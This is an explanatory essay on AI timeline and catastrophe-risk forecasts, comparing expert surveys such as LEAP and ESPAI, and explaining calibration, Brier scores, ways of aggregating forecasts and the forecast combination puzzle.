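# When Safety Researchers Should Depart from Expert Consensus on AI Timelines and Risk

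## What does it mean to depart from an expert consensus?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of their work depends on when AI will match human experts across most kinds of work and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows the answer to either question. Researchers usually give their answers as probabilities, as do the AI experts and practiced forecasters surveyed on the same questions. Some safety researchers' forecasts are far from those of the surveyed groups.

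A case from 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its authors work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is among the best-known advocates of short timelines.

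Six months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who were among the most accurate participants in past forecasting tournaments. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050.

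Some of this gap comes from how the two groups framed their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the panelists did not have to. The panel also answered in April and May, before the evidence that moved Lifland's group most, a report by the independent evaluator METR on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. On the other hand, 2050 is the panel's middle year only if AGI arrives this century, which the panel's answers put at 80%. Those answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only later. The gap is still more than twenty years.

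### Probability forecasts and their scores

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim that will turn out true or false. One outcome rarely shows whether the forecast was good, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Forecasters therefore compare records over many questions, most often with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

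Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same ten events. Ana gives every event an 80% chance and Ben gives every event 60%. If an event happens, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36. Ana does better if eight of the ten events happen, averaging 0.16 to Ben's 0.20. Ben does better if only six happen, averaging 0.24 to Ana's 0.28. If seven happen, they tie at 0.22.

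Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a practical reason to care about the Brier score. If every decision has a threshold probability above which a person should act, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then the forecasting method with the best Brier score also leads to the best decisions on average.

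That assumption fits poorly with rare disasters, where important decisions may depend on whether a risk is 1% or 10%. If the disaster does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01. The difference is tiny compared with the gap between Ana and Ben, so it takes a great many questions to tell such forecasters apart.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, with rain following at those rates, is equally calibrated but has a better score of 0.09.

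*Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts were made hours to years ahead. An AGI forecast for 2050 is made decades ahead, and nobody has a calibration record for AI forecasts that far ahead.

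Forecasters often convert a probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 80% becomes 0.8/0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.39 in this case. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 20% chance has log-odds of about −1.39.

The log-odds scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. If an event has a 10% chance, its odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not triples the odds to 3 to 9, which raises the probability to 25%. A second, independent piece of equal strength takes the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. The probability rose by 15 points and then 25, but the log-odds rose by 1.10 each time. A second piece that only repeats the first should add nothing, and neither should a second expert who got their opinion from the first.

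### A consensus forecast is a statistic

In ordinary speech a consensus is something people share. A consensus forecast is a number that somebody computes from a list of individual forecasts, usually by taking the median or the mean, and the people on the list may disagree wildly. Take two imaginary panels of five who forecast the same event:

| Panel | Forecasts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
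| United | 9%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Split | 1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 50% | 10% | 22% |

Both panels have a median estimate of 10%. A researcher who says 50% disagrees with every member of the united panel and has to explain what all five missed. That estimate matches those of two members of the split panel, so there the researcher has to explain why that camp is right and the 1% camp is wrong. The median alone doesn't show which explanation the researcher needs to give.

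Real surveys of AI experts look more like the split panel. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers several times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). When Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed its 2023 round, the median forecast for full automation of human work by 2048 was 20%. A quarter of respondents were below 1% and a quarter above 60%. (Nobody answered about 2048 directly; these figures come from curves that Adamczewski fitted to each person's answers.)

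The LEAP experts were similarly divided in 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimated that 51% of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the experts gave a median answer of 60%. A quarter of them answered below 30% and a quarter above 81%, so someone could be 21 points above the consensus and still give a lower forecast than a quarter of the panel.

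### Independent impressions and all-things-considered forecasts

Comparing a researcher with a panel requires knowing which of the researcher's two beliefs is being compared. An independent impression is what a person concludes from their own reading of the evidence. They may use other people's arguments, but they give no weight to the fact that other people believe something. An all-things-considered forecast is what they believe after also taking into account what other people believe.

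According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the idea of an independent impression seems to have begun with a comment by a user called Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson wanted a word for each person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Few people used the concept until around 2017, when, according to the same entry, Gregory Lewis made the same distinction using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

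Kokotajlo gave an example in August 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group was estimating how fast AI's contribution to programming was growing, measured as the speed-up AI gives programmers in excess of no speed-up at all. Kokotajlo's own reading of the data was that this excess doubled about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo entered an estimate of five months, partly out of deference to two researchers, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. Three and a half months was Kokotajlo's independent impression, and five months was the all-things-considered estimate.

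Forecasters who call an estimate "all-things-considered" do not always mean that they have deferred to other people's forecasts. In the same update, the term mostly means adjusting a mathematical model for what it leaves out. Brendan Halstead, for instance, cut the model's 70% chance of a fully automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed too confident, without deferring to anyone else's forecast.

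Confusing the two beliefs causes errors in both directions. Suppose a researcher's own reading points to AGI in 2028, and after weighing the panel's 2050 they settle on 2035. If someone quotes 2028 as the researcher's forecast, the departure from the panel looks like 22 years when it is really 15. The opposite mistake, treating an adjusted forecast as the researcher's own reading, distorts pooled forecasts. If ten people each report a number they have already moved toward one prominent colleague's, the average counts that colleague's view many times, and the group looks better informed than it is. How far a researcher should move toward the panel has long been disputed.

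### Three ways to depart

The simplest way to depart from a consensus is to hold a different estimate. A researcher who still disagrees with the panel after taking its view into account must think that they have evidence the panel lacks or that they read the shared evidence better. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree in this way. Patel (2026) hosted the two in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both had followed the same recent progress, but they differed on whether AI systems that improve AI research would set off a long feedback loop even with a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil put the probability of this happening within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

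A researcher can also accept every expert's forecast but combine them differently. In the 2023 ESPAI data, the year in which full automation becomes as likely as not is 2047, 2073 or about 2110, depending on the analyst's choices. Some respondents were asked about machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two wordings ought to give similar dates, but averaging the probabilities gives 2047 for tasks and about 2110 for occupations. Adamczewski pooled both sets of answers and took the median, which gives 2073, though he had very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He also found that the task figure had been reported far more widely. Anyone who cites 2047 as the experts' view is choosing one way of combining their forecasts, perhaps without knowing it.

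The choice of average matters most for small probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary mean is similar for both pairs, at 5.5% and 5.05%. Averaging on the log-odds scale and converting back (the geometric mean of odds) gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. This sensitivity to low forecasts is attractive if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to, but if they were overconfident, one careless answer pulls down the group's estimate. The method also fails if anyone says exactly 0 or 100%, because that one answer determines the result.

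A forecast more extreme than the panel's average can also be justified. Baron and colleagues point out that people give less extreme probabilities when they know they are missing information. If every forecaster says 60%, each on different evidence, someone who could see all of that evidence would be entitled to more than 60%. A researcher who reports 75% in such a case departs from the average without contradicting anyone on the panel.

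The remaining kind of departure is in conduct, where a person accepts the consensus number but acts, or appears to act, as if a different one were true. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds C/L. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 10% should take the precaution, just as someone who puts it at 60% should. The LEAP figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). A researcher who fully accepts them might still spend the next decade on work that matters only if AGI comes early, because the world is least ready for that future. A colleague might wrongly infer that this researcher expects AGI in 2033.

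Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion is less than half of Kokotajlo's, yet by Patel's account they agree that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. They disagree about pausing AI development now, which Erdil thinks is premature. That may be partly because a pause has greater downsides than a plan, so justifying it takes a higher probability.

### Departures in both directions

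Kokotajlo departs from the LEAP panel by expecting shorter timelines. The quarter of ESPAI respondents who gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance depart from their own survey's median in the other direction. Whether a forecast counts as early or late depends on the group it is compared with. Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040, which makes Erdil a skeptic compared with Kokotajlo. It is also later than the dates given by the leaders of the big AI companies, who, as Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025, were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But it is earlier than the LEAP panel's 2050.

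In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Kokotajlo sees more risk, expecting that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. The two forecasts are not exactly comparable, because losing control is not the same as mass death, and Kokotajlo says that we will probably not all be dead by then. Some panelists see less risk than the median because they expect smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into protective rules before anything reaches the scale of a catastrophe.

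Part of the disagreement about risk is disagreement about timelines. Two people might both accept the panel's estimates of a 10% risk under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. If we leave aside the panel's moderate scenario, the one who gives rapid progress a 90% chance arrives at an overall risk of about 9%, and the one who gives it a 20% chance arrives at under 4%. They could argue about catastrophe without noticing that they disagree only about the speed of AI progress up to 2030.

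## What do experts now forecast about AI, and do they agree?

LEAP, the most recent broad source of expert forecasts, is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, the Institute can tell when panelists change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

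### When will AI match human workers?

The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. Assuming it does, the median expert's middle year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The median superforecaster also gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, but with 2047 as the middle year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expect faster progress in the near term too. The median superforecaster thinks that by 2028 a model will probably complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert says 2030 and the public says 2037.

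Other surveys ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, without assuming that it ever will. LEAP's dates assume that it will, which its experts consider 80% likely, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on LEAP's dates (50% divided by 80%). Interpolating between LEAP's 50% date of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065 gives about 2057. This is a rough figure because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

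People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, organizers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045.

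The two groups defined AGI differently, but this explains little of the gap between their forecasts. The summit's organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. That includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. But LEAP sets a higher bar by requiring a commercial product that beats a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. These differences could move the dates by some years in either direction, but the gap is more than twenty years.

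For the far larger 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into a forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their term for machines doing every task, by 2047. For "full automation of labor", which covers occupations rather than tasks, the 50% date was 2116. Both dates were much earlier than the 2022 round's 2060 and 2164.

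AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, that the 2024 results would come soon. Researchers were still analyzing the 2023 answers in November 2026.

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | 50% chance by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 if it happens this century (about 2057 overall) | Median expert's own range, if it happens this century: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
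| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2047 if it happens this century | – |
| 59 safety leaders | Feb 2026 | AI could do over 90% of jobs | 2033 | Middle half of answers: 2031–2036 |
| ESPAI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines could do every task | 2047 | Combined forecast: 10% by 2027 |
| ESPAI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 | Combined forecast: 10% by 2037 |

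Prediction markets agree more with the safety leaders than with the LEAP experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that markets and models based on computing-power trends both have central estimates in the 2030s. Surveyed experts have long forecast a mid-century date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that its median survey respondent gave a one-in-two chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050.

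Forecasts can depend on who is surveyed, even when the milestone has the same name. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a project that follows AI progress closely. Half of the survey's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, seventeen years before the ESPAI date.

### How wording changes the answers

ESPAI's two dates for human-level AI are 69 years apart, and the difference comes from the wording. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about tasks (high-level machine intelligence) or one about occupations (full automation of labor), so the two groups should hold similar views on average. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

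The 2026 review suggests that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later date, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of things AI can already do, while "occupation" makes them think of a particular colleague who is hard to replace. Either way, the respondents probably had no settled date in mind, because a change of wording that should not logically affect the answer moved it by decades.

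Critics raised a different problem with LEAP's first survey, from 2025. The Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. The Institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

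*Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's post announcing the results, described these answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Forecasters who disagree about whether most of the panel could choose "rapid" can still give the same answer. Suppose Carla is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Dev thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Carla answers 23%. Dev also answers 23% if he gives the average share he expects, or 0% if he gives the single most likely outcome.

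A coauthor of the report defended the question because its answers can be scored. Nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid", but the Institute can count votes in 2030 and reward people who predicted them well. The Institute nevertheless revised the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction also matters for the risk forecasts, because LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe depend on the same scenarios. Averaging those forecasts with 23% and 28% as weights works only if most respondents, like Dev, expected the panel to be nearly unanimous.

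Critics also complained that the slow scenario already included a great deal of progress and that there was no option for less. The author replied that "best match" covered that case, and that some panelists had told the Institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The AGI question also depends on what panelists will say, specifically whether more than half will agree that AGI exists. But the 80% is a probability, because the Institute asked how likely that majority is.

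### How likely is a catastrophe?

In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute reported, the median estimates are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, they are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

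The safety leaders answered a broader question about how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 people said 70% or more. Some had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were left alive.

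The ESPAI researchers mostly gave lower answers but disagreed about as much. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the question of how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

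| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% if progress is rapid, 2% if slow |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| ESPAI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |

People who ask a chatbot this question will see less disagreement than exists among researchers. Kauk put it to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they are probably averaging what people have written, and so may give users a false impression that humans agree.

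Wording affects the risk answers too. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. Two versions, one general and one limited to the next hundred years, each had a median of 5%. The third asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, although that is only one way AI could cause it. The effect of wording can be much larger when people estimate small chances. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median answer to an extinction question was 5% when people gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

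Some researchers object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that ESPAI's wording promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Another worry is that people who already fear extinction are more likely to take the survey. Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that people who already feared extinction did not produce the result, but it also shows that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact number, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates.

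A University College London survey gave a different impression by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they mostly aren't concerned about it. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. The London survey had a lower response rate, about 4% by Grace's account, compared with 15% for ESPAI.

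Experts seem to disagree about the chance of an AI "catastrophe" partly because studies set different thresholds for one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts studied in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's much lower forecast, 1% by 2030 even under rapid progress, is for a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people.

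LEAP also asked about a smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. These answers imply about a 15% chance by 2031. If the 18 risks in the other study were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but the two groups still seem to disagree about the next five years.

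Individual researchers at the AI companies give higher estimates in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These researchers chose to speak publicly, so their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical researcher believes.

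An audience can be unrepresentative for the same reason. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, using a version of the ESPAI question that added the condition that AI development is unimpeded. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Opinion about how fast AI *should* advance may be shifting. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% wanted slower progress and a similar share wanted faster progress, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. The surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, which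 could explain some of the change. A change in what researchers want also doesn't necessarily mean that their probabilities have risen.

### How much do experts disagree with each other?

If you pick an expert at random and draw an outcome from that expert's probability distribution, the variance of the outcome is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures their disagreement.

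Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the uncertainty in LEAP's pooled forecast to disagreement between experts, which leaves 49% for the typical expert's own uncertainty. If those are shares of variance, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert (1/√0.49). To account for the panel's disagreement without changing their central estimate, a typical expert would have to widen their range by about 40%.

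Forecasters who agree with each other can still be very uncertain individually. The safety leaders' median years for AGI were close together, but in January 2026 even Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving before 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Two people who both name 2033 may also differ greatly over how likely a much later date is.

Experts also disagree about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply, which would make AGI come early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

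### Which consensus is there to depart from?

Experts do not share a single forecast about AI. The consensus among LEAP's experts and superforecasters is that AGI will arrive around 2057, while the consensus among safety leaders is the early 2030s. A safety researcher who expects AGI in 2033 is in the middle of their own field, but their date is more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's. One who accepts LEAP's date expects AGI later than all 59 of the safety leaders do.

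The LEAP panel is the most useful comparison for timing because it is recent, defines AGI precisely and includes people from several fields. These features do not make its forecasts more accurate than those of the safety leaders. ESPAI is a poor comparison because it gives two dates, and a forecaster can be early or late depending on which one is used.

Experts agree less on the size of the risk. Half of the researchers in the ESPAI survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 5% chance, so a researcher who considers it practically impossible departs from most of them. LEAP's optimists and pessimists also agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. But the survey answers vary so widely that a researcher who says 2% or 30% isn't contradicting a shared expert view.

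How far a researcher departs from expert opinion depends on which forecast they are compared with. A researcher who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2039 has odds of 7 to 3, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20%, or 1 to 4. To justify odds about nine times as high, the researcher would need evidence that the panel has not taken into account and that is about nine times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. A researcher who gives extinction a 25% chance has odds about six times those implied by ESPAI's median of 5%, but less than twice those implied by its mean of 16%.

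## Why is a simple average of forecasts so hard to beat?

The LEAP and ESPAI forecasts are medians and averages that count every respondent equally. Economists have been trying to improve on equal weights since the 1960s, and the simple average has usually done about as well as their alternatives. Some forecasters must be better than others, so a researcher might still want to give more weight to an expert with a good record, or to their own view.

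### How errors cancel

Suppose two people forecast how many gigawatts of data centers a country will build next year, and the answer turns out to be 20. One said 26 and the other said 18. The average of their forecasts, 22, is off by 2, while their individual errors, 6 and 2, average 4. The truth lay between the two forecasts, so their errors partly cancelled. If they had said 26 and 22, both too high, the average of their forecasts would have been off by 4, the same as their average error.

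Under squared-error scoring, such as the Brier score, the error of the average forecast equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Suppose Ana gives an event a 90% chance, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Ana scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.16, for an average of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of their two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened.

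So the more a panel's members disagree, the more their mean forecast improves on the average member's. Of the two imaginary panels with a median of 10%, the united panel's mean has a Brier score only 0.00004 better than its average member's, because its members gave nearly the same forecast. The split panel's mean is better by 0.05.

The average forecast can do better than the average member and still do worse than the best one. Whether it can beat the best member depends on how independent the errors are. If n forecasters have independent errors with the same variance σ² and no bias, the sum of their errors has variance nσ², so the average has an error variance of nσ²/n² = σ²/n. If twenty-five such forecasters were each typically off by ten years, their average forecast would typically be off by about two.

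### The best weights for two forecasters

Now suppose that one forecaster is better than the other. Call the standard deviations of their errors σ1 and σ2, and the correlation between their errors ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined forecast has this error variance:

w²σ1² + (1 − w)²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2

The value of w that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

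Take σ1 = 1, σ2 = 1.2 and ρ = 0.5, so that the second forecaster's typical error is 20% larger and the two tend to err in the same direction. Then w = (1.44 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2) = 0.68. The better forecaster should get about two-thirds of the weight. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on the better forecaster | Weight on the worse forecaster | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
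| 68% (best possible) | 32% | 0.87 |
| 59% | 41% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 32% | 68% | 1.03 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.44 |

The best weights reduce the error variance by about 4%, from 0.91 to 0.87. Equal weights already provide most of the benefit of combining. They beat the better forecaster alone, so even someone who knew which forecaster was better would do worse by ignoring the other.

In practice nobody knows σ1, σ2 or ρ, so anyone combining the forecasts has to estimate the weight from past forecasts, and the estimate will be wrong. In this example, an estimated weight that is off by 0.18 in either direction does no better than equal weights, and a larger error does worse.

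### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969, Bates and Granger published the formula for the best weights to use when combining forecasts. When economists tested weights estimated with it against simple averages, the averages often won. Clemen reviewed the research in 1989 and asked what explained "the robustness of the simple average", as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. Stock and Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after comparing ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that the best methods in their comparison were often those that adjusted their weights to past data very little or not at all.

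The use of simple averages is fairly settled in practice. For example, Consensus Economics, which collects and sells economic forecasts, reports simple averages. Statisticians still disagree about why these averages are so hard to beat, and have offered several explanations that can all be partly true.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from a limited number of past forecasts. They supported this with simulations and by re-examining one of Stock and Watson's studies. If the best weights are close to equal, estimating them adds noise and gains almost nothing. Smith and Wallis also recommended ignoring the correlation between forecasters' errors and weighting each forecaster only by their accuracy. In the example above, this method would give the better forecaster 59% of the weight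 and produce an error variance of 0.88, which is about three-quarters of the possible gain, without estimating ρ.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Weights are estimated in practice, so they vary from sample to sample, whereas the standard proof that the best weights can't do worse than equal weights treats them as fixed. If the estimated weight w is independent of the two forecasts, y1 and y2, this variation adds var(w) × var(y1 − y2) to the error variance, so it does more harm when the forecasters disagree more. The weight may also be correlated with the forecasts, since people usually compute both from the same data. The combination can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that a combination with estimated weights may be worse than equal weights,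 and possibly worse than a single forecaster.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, checked whether it is, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions about the US economy since 1968. They compared a simple average with estimated weights for all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP for more than 40 of the same quarters. On quarters not used to estimate the weights, the simple average was more accurate in about half of the groups.

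Forecasters in the survey had errors of similar size, and every pair had positively correlated errors. Elliott and Liao then simulated many panels with these two features. In the great majority, the best possible weights reduced the error by less than 5% compared with equal weights. But estimating the weights for m forecasters from T past forecasts raises the error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. With seven forecasters and 100 past forecasts, the increase is 6%, which is larger than the possible gain in nearly all the simulated panels. With 200 past forecasts it is 3%, which is still larger than the possible gain in 90% of them.

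By the same formula, ideal weights for the pair in the table would reduce error by about 4.5% of the best achievable error, while estimating one weight adds 1/T of that error, where T is the number of resolved questions both people answered. Estimated weights therefore start to beat the simple average after roughly 22 such questions. Nobody has 22 resolved forecasts about AI made decades ahead, and many AI forecasters don't have 22 resolved questions in common at any range.

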